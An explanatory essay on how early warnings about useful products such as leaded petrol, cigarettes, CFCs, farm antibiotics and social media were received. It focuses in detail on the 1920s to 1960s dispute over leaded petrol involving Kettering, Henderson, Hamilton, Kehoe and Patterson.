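# How early critics of useful technologies were treated, and how their warnings gained a hearing

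## Five useful products and the first warnings about them

Leaded petrol, cigarettes, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), antibiotics in animal feed and social media each gained large numbers of users before anyone had measured the harm that critics attributed to them. Each drew an early warning, meaning a reasoned claim that a product will cause harm, made before anyone has measured it in the people or the environment at risk. The critics usually had some evidence from chemistry, animals or small groups of people with heavy exposure, but they had no count of the injured. Meanwhile, the makers' customers could feel the benefit the same day.

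### What the products did for their users

From 1923, oil companies added tetraethyl lead to petrol to stop engine knock, the rattle of fuel igniting too early in the cylinder. Knock limited how far an engine could compress its fuel, and higher compression gave more power and more miles to the gallon. A filling station in Dayton, Ohio, was the first to sell the new petrol, on 2 February 1923, according to the American Oil & Gas Historical Society. In October 1924 Thomas Midgley, who ran fuel research at General Motors, said that more than 10,000 outlets were selling it, according to Kovarik (2005) in *ETHYL*. By the mid-1930s at least 70 per cent of American petrol contained the additive, according to Needleman and Gee in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. The often repeated figure of 90 per cent matches the manufacturer's advertising.

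Lead seemed hard to give up because geologists after the First World War expected American oil to last only another 20 or 30 years, and efficient engines could make it last longer. Kovarik (1994), in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, describes General Motors' own work on two alternatives, benzene and alcohol, which also stopped knock but had to make up between a tenth and a half of the fuel. A few grams of tetraethyl lead, costing about a penny, treated a gallon.

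Midgley also led the General Motors team that chose CFCs, compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, as refrigerants in 1928. Earlier refrigerators ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and a leak could poison a household or start a fire. CFCs did not burn and were almost non-toxic. Schummer (2020), in *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, gives world output of the two main types as about 20,000 tonnes in 1945 and more than 800,000 in 1974. CFCs were much easier to replace in some uses than in others. Refrigeration had no equally safe substitute ready, but by the mid-1970s over half of American consumption went into aerosol cans (Federal Register, 1993), and hairspray could be sprayed with a pump instead.

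A growth promoter is an antibiotic that farmers feed to healthy livestock in low doses to make them gain weight faster. American researchers announced the effect in 1949, the United States licensed antibiotic feeds in 1951 and Britain legalised them in 1953. For pigs, *Antibiotics and Opportunities of Their Alternatives in Pig Production* puts the expected improvement at 4 to 16 per cent in weight gain and 2 to 7 per cent in feed efficiency. These gains mattered in Britain, which was just emerging from food rationing and was short of foreign currency. Kirchhelle (2018), in *Swann Song*, found that officials who wanted more meat and fewer feed imports did much to promote the feeds, even though the government's own trials on less crowded farms had produced disappointing results. By 1958 perhaps half of British pigs were eating antibiotics.

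Social media let anyone keep in touch with distant friends and relatives and publish to strangers for free, without a printer or a broadcaster. Facebook opened to the general public in September 2006 and reported a billion monthly users in October 2012. Leaving was hard because friends, sports clubs and small firms' customers stayed on the platform.

Cigarettes are the weakest example of a useful product. They gave smokers pleasure, a brief lift in alertness and something to offer a stranger, but much of the relief regular smokers felt came from easing their craving for the next cigarette. Americans smoked about 54 cigarettes per adult in 1900 and more than 4,300 in 1963, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. No one relied on cigarettes for transport or food, but dependence and social custom made them hard to give up. Tobacco farmers also wanted them sold for the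 income, and tax collectors for the revenue.

### When the warnings came

The dates in this timeline are American unless an entry names another place.

| Product | Mass use | First serious warning | First direct evidence of harm to the public | First binding restriction | Main phase-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | On sale 1923; most petrol by the mid-1930s | 1922 | 1970s | 1924 (local, temporary); 1973 (federal health limit) | Mid-1970s to 1996; worldwide by 2021 |
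| Cigarettes | 1910s and 1920s | 1929 (Germany) | 1939 (Germany, small study); 1950 (US and Britain) | 1965 (warning labels) | None |
| CFCs | 1930s in refrigerators; after 1945 in aerosols | 1974 | 1984 and 1985 (ozone loss over Antarctica) | 1975 (Oregon); 1978 (federal, aerosols) | 1996 in rich countries; 2010 elsewhere |
| Growth promoters | 1951; Britain 1953 | 1952 (Britain) | Mid-1960s (Britain) | Early 1970s (Britain) | 1986 (Sweden); 2006 (EU); 2017 (US, medically important drugs) |
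| Social media | 2006 to 2012 | 2011 | Disputed; experiments from about 2020 | 2022 (EU Digital Services Act) | None |

Several entries depend on what counts as a restriction or as harm. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey stopped sales of leaded petrol after the factory deaths of 1924, but the bans did not last. The first federal limit meant to protect health came in December 1973. Bridbord and Hanson, two of the officials who drafted it, describe the drafting in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009). Some American states had outlawed cigarettes around 1900, largely on moral grounds.

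In 1929 Fritz Lickint, a German physician, warned about tobacco after noticing how many lung cancer patients smoked. Proper comparisons of patients with people who did not have the disease came later, and the large ones did not appear until 1950.

With CFCs, scientists in 1984 and 1985 reported a loss of ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light, but nobody had counted extra skin cancers. On farms, British bacteriologists in the 1960s followed drug-resistant salmonella from calves to people. Their work showed that resistant bacteria could spread this way, but not how much of the resistance in hospitals began on farms, and Kirchhelle notes that agriculture's overall share is still disputed. The dates for social media are the least certain. In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics warned of "Facebook depression" in teenagers. Researchers have since paid people to leave Facebook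 for some weeks and measured their mood, but they have not settled how much harm the platforms do.

### Why the harm stayed hidden

Latency is the time between exposure and detectable harm. Smokers who developed lung cancer had typically smoked for decades. CFC molecules last 40 to 150 years in the air, according to Schummer, and drift only slowly up to the stratosphere, where they do their damage. A product can therefore look safe throughout the years when people are deciding whether to adopt it. The harm can also continue long after it is discovered. In the preface to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of case histories, the agency's director wrote of "pipelines" of consequences from asbestos and CFCs that no later ban could stop.

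The harm may also be small for each person but large in total. As a hypothetical example, suppose an exposure takes five points off every child's IQ. On a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3 per cent of children would normally score below 70. If the average fell to 95, about 4.8 per cent would. The number of children with a serious disability would double, but no doctor could identify the cause in any one child, and most parents would notice nothing.

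A researcher could find such a shift by comparing exposed people with unexposed ones, if some people had escaped exposure. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985) that if everybody smoked twenty cigarettes a day, studies would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because only inherited differences would separate the sick from the well. Exposure to leaded petrol was nearly universal, since city dwellers all breathed the exhaust, and exposure to CFCs was universal. The British chemist James Lovelock found CFCs in the air throughout his voyage towards Antarctica in 1971.

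When every place is contaminated, researchers have to compare exposure at different times. They could do this for lead once its consumption fell. *Lead in petrol* (1990), an article in the World Health Organization's statistical quarterly, reported that national surveys from 1976 onwards showed lead levels in Americans' blood falling closely in step with the lead in petrol. It is awkward for a regulator to wait for such evidence, because someone must first cut the exposure to obtain it.

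But the benefits came at once and went to the buyer. A driver could hear that the engine had stopped knocking, and a farmer could measure the pig's extra weight. The European Environment Agency drew the same contrast for public decisions, where the costs of prevention are tangible, come soon and fall on identifiable firms, while the costs of doing nothing come later and are spread among many people. These later costs also often fall on people who did not buy the product, such as children living beside main roads in the case of leaded petrol.

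### Dead workers and an unharmed public

Lead visibly injured people in the factories. In late October 1924, men making tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and turn violent, and five died within a week. Workers at a DuPont plant in the same state called their plant the "house of butterflies", after the insects they imagined. Lewis (1985), in *Lead Poisoning*, gives a total of 15 deaths at all the plants, while the figures in Kovarik's history add up to at least 19.

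These men had breathed concentrated vapour. Motorists bought the additive diluted about a thousand to one, and Midgley told reporters that nobody had reported any ill effects after more than a year of public sale. That may well have been true, but people were looking for mania and sudden death, and the critics feared slower poisoning. In 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, had warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. The service's head, the Surgeon General, then wrote to General Motors' chairman that lead poisoning was "of the cumulative type", often the result of tiny daily doses.

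Neither the factory deaths nor a year without incident at filling stations could settle whether Clark was right. But the deaths put lead on the front pages and forced a federal conference in May 1925. Afterwards the companies made their plants much safer, Lewis records, but the federal government set no compulsory limit on lead in the fuel itself until the 1970s. The safer plants protected workers, but they also meant that newspapers no longer had victims they could photograph.

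### Scientists, insiders and campaigners

The people who gave these warnings held different positions, which affected what they could know and what could happen to them. An early-warning scientist publishes evidence of a possible hazard, usually without alleging that anyone has broken a rule. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, did this after working out from published reaction data, without access to company secrets, that CFCs would destroy ozone.

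A whistleblower is an insider who discloses an organisation's wrongdoing or a danger that it has concealed. Frances Haugen, a product manager who gave Facebook's internal research to the press and American regulators in 2021, is an example. Inside knowledge alone does not make someone a whistleblower. DuPont engineers who visited Bayway in September 1924, weeks before the deaths, found its precautions "grossly inadequate", according to Kovarik, but their judgement stayed in a confidential report.

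Campaigners set out to change the rules, and often rely on other people's research. New Zealand's Environmental Defence Society, for example, petitioned a government advisory council about leaded petrol in 1973 (Wilson and Horrocks, 2008, *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*). Researchers can also become campaigners. Molina and Rowland followed their paper with a press conference to call for a ban on CFC hairsprays and deodorants, and the aerosol industry responded with personal attacks and blacklisting (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*).

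People confuse these roles in everyday usage. The Independent described a university chemist who campaigned against leaded petrol from the late 1960s as a "whistle-blowing scientist", although he was outside the industry. The difference matters because laws that protect whistleblowers mostly cover employees who report a breach, and a professor who calls a lawful product dangerous has reported no breach. Any of these critics may face retaliation, which is a penalty for giving a warning, such as lost funding, dismissal, a lawsuit or a misconduct charge. Scientific disagreement, even in a harsh review, does not count as retaliation.

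### Who had to prove what, and two ways to be wrong

Because evidence was missing on both sides, the outcome depended heavily on the burden of proof, the written or assumed rule about whether critics must show harm or makers must show safety. In New Zealand, for example, the Toxic Substances Board recommended taking lead out of petrol on health grounds in 1981. Two years later the Ministry of Energy proposed doing nothing until a national blood survey had shown a need to act, and Wilson and Horrocks found that the additive's supplier also argued for this survey. With the burden on critics, missing data favoured keeping lead in petrol, whereas it would have favoured removing lead if makers had had to show safety.

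The precautionary principle holds that scientific uncertainty alone does not justify delaying protection against serious harm. American agencies acted in that spirit in March 1978, when they ordered an end to CFCs in most spray cans. Japanese scientists published the first report of seasonal ozone loss over Antarctica six years later, according to Andersen and colleagues' chronology. The EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) describes the exemptions for some medical inhalers and other uses the agencies judged essential.

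Either rule can produce mistakes. A false negative occurs when authorities fail to act on a real hazard despite a warning, as happened with leaded petrol between 1922 and the 1970s. A regulatory false positive occurs when they restrict something because of a suspected hazard, but strong later evidence shows that the hazard did not exist. Saccharin is a fair example. After it caused bladder tumours in rats, Congress in 1977 required a cancer warning on foods containing it. Congress repealed the requirement in 2000, after researchers had shown that the tumours arose through a process that does not occur in people.

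The five products are remembered because their critics were largely right or, in the case of social media, are widely thought to have been. They therefore cannot show how often such warnings are wrong. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) acknowledged the same gap in the agency's first collection of cases.

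## Who had to prove what: leaded petrol, 1922 to 1926

William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service about lead dust in a letter in October 1922, four months before the first public sale of leaded petrol. He added that early production of the additive had already caused several very serious cases of lead poisoning. A. M. Stimson, the assistant surgeon general who received the letter, wanted the service to run its own experiments, but the head of the division that would have done the work disagreed. He argued that experiments might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether the fuel was a risk to people, so the service should rely on the industry for data. Rosner and Markowitz (1985) trace this exchange through the service's letters in *A 'Gift of God'?*.

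This advice put the burden of proof on the critics before anyone had debated it. Motorists would test the fuel by using it, and the makers would hold the results. When Surgeon General Hugh Cumming then wrote to General Motors' chairman, Midgley replied that the company had given the matter "very serious consideration" but that "no actual experimental data has been taken". He was still confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

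### The Bureau of Mines study

General Motors expected people to distrust a safety study it ran itself. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and expert on exhaust gases, turned down its offer of work because the terms gave him too little freedom, according to Kovarik. The company instead paid the US Bureau of Mines, a federal agency, to do the research.

Over the next year the company gained more control over what the bureau could publish. The agreement of September 1923 left the bureau fairly free to report its final conclusions, although Charles Kettering, General Motors' head of research, had asked it to tell the newspapers nothing until then. In June 1924 the company obtained the right to see every manuscript for "comment and criticism". Two months later the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and its partners had just formed to sell the additive, asked for the right to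 approve them too, and the bureau agreed. Rosner and Markowitz found that bureau staff even avoided the word "lead" in their own letters so that any leak to the press would do less damage.

The researchers kept monkeys, dogs, rabbits, guinea pigs and pigeons in a chamber and piped in diluted exhaust from an engine running on leaded petrol. They did this 188 times over about eight months. The animals grew normally, showed no signs of poisoning and had stored no measurable lead. The bureau released these results the day after the fifth Bayway worker died.

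Henderson thought the experiment did not reproduce the conditions in a garage. The bureau had diluted the exhaust to a standard that he and his colleagues had devised for a road tunnel, but the air in garages was often much dirtier. The chamber was also so well ventilated that dust could not build up, whereas in a garage it gathered for months. In a letter to the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour organisation, Henderson (1925) proposed a more realistic test, in which the researchers would run exhaust through the empty chamber for several weeks, turn off the engine, and then make the animals live in the dust.

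Alice Hamilton, a leading authority on lead poisoning who taught at Harvard, wrote to Cumming in February 1925 that workers would always doubt a reassuring result that General Motors had paid for. The company had also started selling the fuel without waiting for the results. She asked the Public Health Service to carry out an impartial study.

Later experiments gave Henderson some support. When the bureau used five times the normal dose of additive, the animals still looked healthy, but some of them stored lead. After six months without cleaning, the dust on the chamber floor was 10.5 per cent lead. Frederick Flinn, a Columbia University physiologist whom the companies had also commissioned, exposed 24 rats to vapour from leaded petrol. All of them died and had lead in their bodies, though Flinn pointed out that people would not have the same exposure. Company money therefore did not prevent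 unfavourable results.

### Local bans and a voluntary halt

After the deaths at Bayway, several cities and states stopped sales despite the bureau's reassurance. New York City kept its ban for more than three years. New York State barred only the sale of the concentrated additive to the public and let filling stations keep selling the mixed fuel. The state's health commissioner, M. Nicoll, complained that a motorist could fill up legally in Buffalo and face punishment on reaching New York City.

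On 5 May 1925 the Ethyl corporation suspended sales of leaded petrol nationwide. It had sold about 300 million gallons by then. Cumming, who had no legal power to stop the sales, called the companies, scientists, health officials and trade unions to a conference in Washington on 20 May.

### The conference of 20 May 1925

The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) record the meeting verbatim. It ran from ten in the morning to a quarter to six. One cabinet member had expected it to take several days, but Henderson asked to finish that evening because he and his colleagues had come at their own expense.

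Kettering, by then president of the Ethyl corporation, presented the case for saving fuel. Cars used only about 5 per cent of the energy in petrol, he said, and Americans would burn 12 billion gallons that year and 15 billion the next. His engineers could already build engines that were at least 50 per cent more efficient, if the fuel did not knock. The saving was real, but most motorists did not yet have it, because it made no sense for manufacturers to redesign their cars until the fuel was widely on sale.

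Frank Howard of Standard Oil, speaking for the Ethyl corporation, called the additive an "apparent gift of God". He said the companies could not in good conscience abandon it "merely because of our fears" and should do so only if it was proved harmful.

The companies could also point to a clean public record. Emery Hayhurst, who represented Ohio's health department, had written to the health commissioners of 13 cities. Eleven replied, and none knew of anyone the fuel had made ill. Henry Vaughan, Detroit's health commissioner, reported interviews with 170 men who had handled the fuel or the concentrated additive for an average of 11 months. Most had spilled it on themselves, but they described nothing worse than temporary burning and blotches on the skin. Hayhurst argued that 27 months of sales should have produced at least a few suspected poisonings, especially among people unusually sensitive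 to lead, but he admitted that slow poisoning might take longer to appear.

Few people knew that Hayhurst was also a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation. According to Needleman and Gee, he privately told the Public Health Service a week before the conference that he could "quite agree" with a colleague who wanted to keep lead out of public use, but he feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions".

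David Edsall, dean of Harvard's medical school, accepted that factories could make the additive reasonably safely, but he worried about garages and exhaust fumes. He said that in other lead trades only a few workers developed the well-known symptoms, such as colic or paralysis, while many more had anaemia, stomach trouble or vague ill health, which doctors easily overlooked. He therefore gave almost no weight to reports that nobody had fallen ill. He also compared garage workers with house painters. A factory manager could enforce precautions, but painters worked on their own and often ignored them, so governments were increasingly removing lead from paint.

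Henderson made a similar objection to Hayhurst's survey. He said 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would miss a mild case of poisoning from inhaled lead. In the hat-making town of Danbury, Connecticut, local doctors had failed to recognise mercury poisoning even in men whose hands shook too badly to lift a glass of water.

Henderson also estimated the dose of lead that people would breathe in the street, using his own measurements of carbon monoxide. He calculated that an engine running on leaded petrol gave off about 1 milligram of lead with every 0.8 litres of carbon monoxide. A person breathes up to 5,000 litres of air in ten hours. On a busy street about one part in 10,000 of that air was carbon monoxide, so a person could inhale half a litre of the gas and with it roughly half a milligram of lead. He cited an authority who thought that 1 milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning.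 His estimate assumed that all the lead left the exhaust pipe, and he said that any lead that stuck in the muffler would reduce the dose.

Hamilton said she knew of no lead trade that was entirely safe, even with medical supervision and a conscientious employer. Managers might control conditions in a factory, she said, but "how are you going to control the whole country?" She cited a poisonous solvent that Britain had used on its fighting planes during the First World War. After 12 workers died, British chemists found a replacement, although the country badly needed the planes. She asked American chemists to do the same for lead.

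Both sides agreed that lead was an industrial poison, that there was no known case of a motorist poisoned by the fuel, and that nobody had followed exposed people for long. They disagreed about what to do until there was better evidence. Joseph Aub, who researched lead at Harvard, calculated that putting the additive in all American petrol would scatter 50,000 tons of lead a year, and he wanted proof of safety first. The doctor who had treated the Bayway survivors also wanted to keep the fuel off the market until someone had shown that it was not poisonous. Howard wanted proof of harm before the companies gave up the additive.

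This dispute came to a head over the wording of the final resolution. Nicoll and Haven Emerson, a public health professor at Columbia, proposed that a committee of experts study the fuel and that sales remain suspended until it reported. The Ethyl corporation's representatives said they had no plans to resume sales but objected to any instruction from the conference. The delegates removed the clause on suspension and praised the company's decision to stop temporarily. Motorists were equally protected for the time being, but the company could still decide when to resume sales. The critics did secure a promise that only public money would pay for the new study.

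### The claim that lead had no substitute

In April 1925 Midgley told the American Chemical Society that tetraethyl lead was the only available material that could prevent engine knock. Kettering was more careful at the conference. He said that alcohols, benzene and compounds related to benzene allowed high compression without knock, but that the "great volume" of ordinary petrol did not. He did not explain why refiners could not mix those substances into ordinary petrol.

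Howard then used Baltimore as an example because he wanted to show that the public could use a poisonous fuel without obvious harm. He said that blends containing benzol, the commercial name for benzene, made up 70 per cent of the motor fuel sold there in 1923. Most of these blends were 40 to 50 per cent benzol.

The companies' own work also contradicts Midgley's claim. In October 1921 Midgley drove a high-compression car from Dayton to Indianapolis on petrol containing 30 per cent alcohol, and told fellow engineers that alcohol had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages". A few months after the Washington conference, Howard wrote to Kettering that benzol blends prevented knock at least as well as leaded petrol. Kovarik, who quotes the letter, concludes that the companies' claim was untrue and that their leaders knew it.

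The companies had a better argument about cost and supply. In 1921 Midgley estimated that alcohol made from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon and that benzene from coal could meet only about a fifth of the country's fuel needs. Neither figure ruled out blending these fuels with petrol. At the proportions used in Baltimore, that much benzene would have treated 40 to 50 per cent of all American petrol. The Ford Motor Company, a competitor of General Motors, later told a member of the expert committee that producers were reportedly making alcohol for 10 to 20 cents a gallon. Even so, lead was far cheaper, and it promised large profits. Midgley calculated in 1923 that the companies could earn three cents a gallon on a fifth of the market, or about $36 million a year.

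Benzene was dangerous too. Many of the Bureau of Mines' guinea pigs died after breathing high concentrations of benzol, and scientists later found that benzene causes cancer. Alcohol was the safer alternative, but the conference never compared its cost with the possible harm from lead. The New York World reported that the organisers had planned to hear from inventors of other additives but decided at the last minute that the subject was outside the meeting's scope. During a break, Hamilton told Kettering there were thousands of better things to put in petrol. He offered her twice her salary to name one, according to a colleague's memoir, although his own laboratory had tested several.

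### The committee's study of 252 men

Cumming appointed seven specialists, including Edsall. They met in June 1925 and signed their report in January 1926. Clark, who had given the original warning, worked on the study as a chemist. In *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926), the U.S. Public Health Service says the investigators had no time to follow new users, so they looked for men who had already used the fuel for a long time. They found them in and around Dayton and Cincinnati, Ohio.

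| Group | Men | Work | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | Drivers for the city of Dayton | Ordinary petrol |
| B | 77 | Drivers for a Dayton utility company | Leaded petrol |
| C | 21 | Garage workers and petrol handlers | Ordinary petrol |
| D | 57 | Garage workers and petrol handlers | Leaded petrol |
| E | 61 | Industrial workers | Lead dust at work |

Group E, men who worked with lead every day, served as a check on the method. If the tests could not detect lead in these men, a clean result in the other groups would mean little. The investigators measured lead in the men's faeces and tested the strength of their wrists and fingers, which lead can weaken. They also looked for stippling, a speckling of the red blood cells that can be an early sign of lead's effects.

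The investigators found some stippling of red blood cells but no obvious outward signs of lead poisoning from the fuel. The committee concluded that there were "at present" no good grounds for banning leaded petrol, provided that proper regulations controlled its distribution and use.

The committee acknowledged how little this proved. It had studied few people for a short time, and it warned that heavier use of the fuel might create very different conditions. The small amounts of lead stored in some men's bodies might also eventually cause recognisable poisoning or chronic disease. The committee urged the government to continue the research, but the Public Health Service did not, and Robert Kehoe, the companies' own medical adviser, largely took over the field.

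The number of men in the study limited how rare an illness it could reliably detect. If a proportion *p* of exposed people develop an illness, the chance of finding no cases among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a study that finds no cases cannot confidently rule out any rate below that. Groups B and D together contained 134 men exposed to leaded petrol, so the limit is 3/134, or about 2.2 per cent. For the 57 garage workers and petrol handlers alone, it is about 5 per cent.

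These are upper limits, and the true rate could have been zero. But Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau had told the conference that about 767,000 Americans worked as drivers, garage hands and filling-station attendants. If 2.2 per cent of them had fallen ill, there would have been about 17,000 cases. The calculation also rests on two unsafe assumptions, that the men were typical of everyone exposed and that any harm had already appeared. All 252 were adult men, so the study did not cover children, and a survey of current workers can miss people who left because they were ill.

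The committee also lacked a good estimate of how much lead the public would breathe. One member, Reid Hunt of Harvard, made a "very tentative" estimate of 0.02 micrograms per cubic metre, according to Kovarik. Henderson's calculation implies about 100 micrograms, 5,000 times as much. Hunt relied on an Ethyl Corporation laboratory test in which 70 per cent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Kovarik objects that an engine could not keep storing lead like this, and notes that independent researchers in the 1960s found far more lead in the air than Hunt had predicted.

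A second public conference adopted the report unanimously on 19 January 1926, after which the companies were free to return to the market. The Public Health Service recommended a maximum of 3 cubic centimetres of additive per gallon, and the Ethyl corporation agreed to it voluntarily. According to Needleman and Gee, this relieved the pressure on the government to impose the regulations the committee had wanted.

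### What happened to the critics

The leading critics were able to speak freely. Edsall helped write the official report. Hamilton kept her post at Harvard and attended the conference that adopted the report. She had asked for an impartial study by the Public Health Service and got one, but the fuel she wanted to replace went back on sale.

Needleman and Gee write that Henderson lost long-standing contracts with both the Bureau of Mines and Standard Oil soon after he criticised the bureau's arrangement with General Motors. This may have been retaliation, but they cite no document for the lost contracts, and their account shows only that one event followed the other. Henderson was still a professor at Yale when he spoke in Washington.

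In a speech on 21 April 1925, which *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes, he had also predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

By the mid-1930s most American petrol contained lead, and rival sellers had a commercial reason to remind customers of the danger. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition, ordered competitors to stop disparaging the fuel. Doctors and campaigners could still criticise it, but companies selling alternatives could not warn their customers about lead. The 1926 committee had found no grounds for a ban "at present" and had asked for more research. The government had still not done that research when the commission's order called leaded petrol "entirely safe".

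## Industry control of lead research and how outsiders broke it

After the 1926 report, Robert Kehoe, the companies' medical adviser, urged the Public Health Service not to continue its research on leaded petrol. He saw no immediate danger to the public and thought the industry, not the taxpayer, should pay for any more studies. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) quotes this advice and reports that, as a result, nearly all American research on lead in the general population came from Kehoe's laboratory for about forty years.

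### Kehoe's laboratory

Kehoe was a young physiology instructor at the University of Cincinnati when Charles Kettering hired him in May 1924 to investigate the hazards at the additive plants. The Ethyl corporation, DuPont and General Motors later gave an initial $130,000 for a laboratory at the university, according to Needleman and Gee, and Kehoe became its director. He was also a professor of industrial medicine and the Ethyl corporation's medical director. The university paid him one dollar a year, and the lead industry paid the rest of his salary and most of his research costs. Other specialists respected him, and he was president of two national societies for occupational health.

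Kehoe was open about the arrangement. He told the university's president that his laboratory was the only source of new information on health standards for lead, and later told a Senate subcommittee that the additive's makers and distributors had paid for most of the research.

At the 1925 conference he had promised that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed "an actual hazard", but said they would not give it up over mere opinion. Nriagu calls this the "show me the data" approach. It works only if someone other than the seller can afford to collect the data.

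### Four claims and a faulty comparison

Kehoe argued that lead was a natural part of the human body and that people excreted about as much as they took in. He held that poisoning began only above a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood for infants and young children. He concluded that lead from petrol did not endanger the public.

To find out how much lead was normal, Kehoe needed people who had not been near the additive. He first tested men who did other jobs at the Dayton plant, and found lead in them too. David Edsall and Yandell Henderson objected that everyone in the plant might be breathing the fumes. Kehoe eventually accepted this and went to a farming village outside Mexico City, far from industry. The villagers also had lead in their bodies, which he took as proof that it was natural. But he had also found lead in the pottery they cooked in and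 ate from, as Needleman (1998) points out in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*.

If the "unexposed" men already carry enough lead to harm them slightly, the exposed men will look healthier by comparison than they are. Kehoe had shown that lead was common, but not that it was natural or harmless. In *The Metabolism of Lead in Man in Health and Disease* (1960), he still called lead in the human body "inevitable".

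His argument about excretion had a similar weakness. In experiments with volunteers, he found that lead intake and excretion usually came into balance, but they can balance at any level. A person who takes in more lead will eventually excrete more, but only after the amount in the body has risen.

The threshold depended on what counted as poisoning. Kehoe meant an illness that a doctor could recognise, so a child whom lead had made slightly slower at school would not have counted.

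### Patterson's clean laboratory

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), came to the subject by accident. He had used lead in meteorites to work out that the Earth was about 4.5 billion years old. Lead from the air, water and chemicals in ordinary laboratories kept contaminating his samples, so he built a chamber with filtered air and purified chemicals, where everyone wore gowns and masks. Kehoe's laboratory had no such precautions, so stray lead raised its lowest readings.

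Patterson described his next steps in a 1995 interview for Caltech's oral history collection. He used sediments on the ocean floor to calculate how much lead had passed through the sea each year over millions of years. Published figures for modern rivers implied that about 100 times as much was now entering the sea. He did not trust those figures, so he went to sea and measured the lead in the water at different depths. Surface water, which mixes only slowly with the water below, contained far more lead than deep water. Leaded petrol had put more than enough lead into the air to explain the difference.

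Patterson's funding came from outside Kehoe's field, but some of it came from the oil industry. Harrison Brown, a senior colleague, had persuaded the Atomic Energy Commission that Patterson's work was relevant to uranium supplies, and a group of oil companies that it might help them find oil. The companies therefore paid for some of the research that led Patterson to leaded petrol.

Patterson could not measure the natural level of lead in living people, because everyone had absorbed some pollution. He estimated it from the behavior of barium instead. The body needs calcium and absorbs much less barium, which is chemically similar but poisonous. Plants and the animals that eat them do the same, so the ratio of barium to calcium falls by a factor of about 100 from rock to people. Patterson expected lead to follow the same pattern, but the ratio of lead to calcium in Americans was about the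 same as in rock. He concluded that they carried roughly 100 times the natural amount of lead.

This estimate was indirect and relied on other people's measurements of lead in bones, which he considered poor. Years later he and his colleagues analysed the teeth and bones of Native Americans who had lived thousands of years ago in places without metalworking. They found that modern Americans had about 1,000 times as much lead, so his first estimate had been too low.

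### The 1965 paper and the lost contracts

In 1965 Kathryn Boucot, who edited the *Archives of Environmental Health*, invited Patterson to write an editorial, but he sent a long article instead. He called the lead levels in modern people "typical" and kept the word "natural" for levels before human pollution. According to Caltech's *Getting the Lead Out*, he wrote that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult". He had measured pollution, not illness, and inferred the harm from the size of the increase in lead.

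Boucot asked Kehoe to review the article. Kehoe called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of the subject but recommended publication, because the argument had to be "faced and demolished". He wrote that people had changed the mineral content of their surroundings and their own bodies in many ways, and seemed able to adapt to the extra lead. Patterson answered that a few thousand years of exposure was far too short for humans to evolve any protection.

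Kehoe's review was harsh, but it expressed scientific disagreement and helped get Patterson's article published. Herbert Stokinger, a Public Health Service toxicologist and a friend of Kehoe's, regretted that the journal had published the article, but admitted that it had prompted other groups to begin a "large and necessary" programme of research.

Patterson also described treatment that does look like retaliation. In a 1992 letter to Herbert Needleman, a fellow lead researcher, he wrote that visitors from the Ethyl corporation had tried to "buy me out through research support". He responded with a lecture predicting that scientists would one day show that the company was poisoning people, and that its operations would shut down. Afterward, the Public Health Service did not renew a long-standing contract with him, and neither did the American Petroleum Institute. Some of Caltech's trustees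 asked his department head to dismiss him. In the 1995 interview he said the oil companies had also tried to stop his funding from the Atomic Energy Commission.

Patterson gave these accounts himself, about thirty years later. Oil companies that had hoped to find oil were free to stop paying for research on pollution, but asking his other sponsors and his employer to drop him would have been much harder to justify. Caltech kept him, and he said that Robert Sharp, his division head, had done his best to protect him. He later got money from the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health.

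### The Muskie hearings of 1966

In June 1966, Edmund Muskie's Senate subcommittee on air and water pollution heard Kehoe and Patterson a week apart. Surgeon General William Stewart had already testified that low doses of lead might harm children and pregnant women, and had mentioned studies that suggested a link with mental disability in children.

Muskie asked Kehoe whether doctors agreed that lead did no harm below the level of recognised poisoning. "I don't think that many people would be as certain as I am," Kehoe replied. He said he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive". He also testified that lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen since the Second World War, despite growing traffic, because coal pollution was better controlled. Needleman objects that Kehoe's team had taken more of its early samples near industry, which might explain the fall. Patterson told the senators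 that a separate national monitoring network had recorded a rise in Cincinnati.

Patterson testified that natural processes moved about 10,000 tons of lead a year, while human activity released millions. He reported 0.17 parts per million of lead in the blood of city dwellers and 0.11 in people outside cities. In Kehoe's units these figures are 17 and 11 micrograms per 100 grams, so both groups were far below his safety threshold of 80. Patterson replied that the body's response to a poison changes continuously with the dose, so the illness doctors recognised was only the extreme end of the range.

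When Muskie asked whether it was logical to distinguish natural lead levels from typical ones, Patterson answered, "Not if your purpose is to sell lead." He also said that health agencies had violated their duty by working with the lead industry to judge whether its product was safe.

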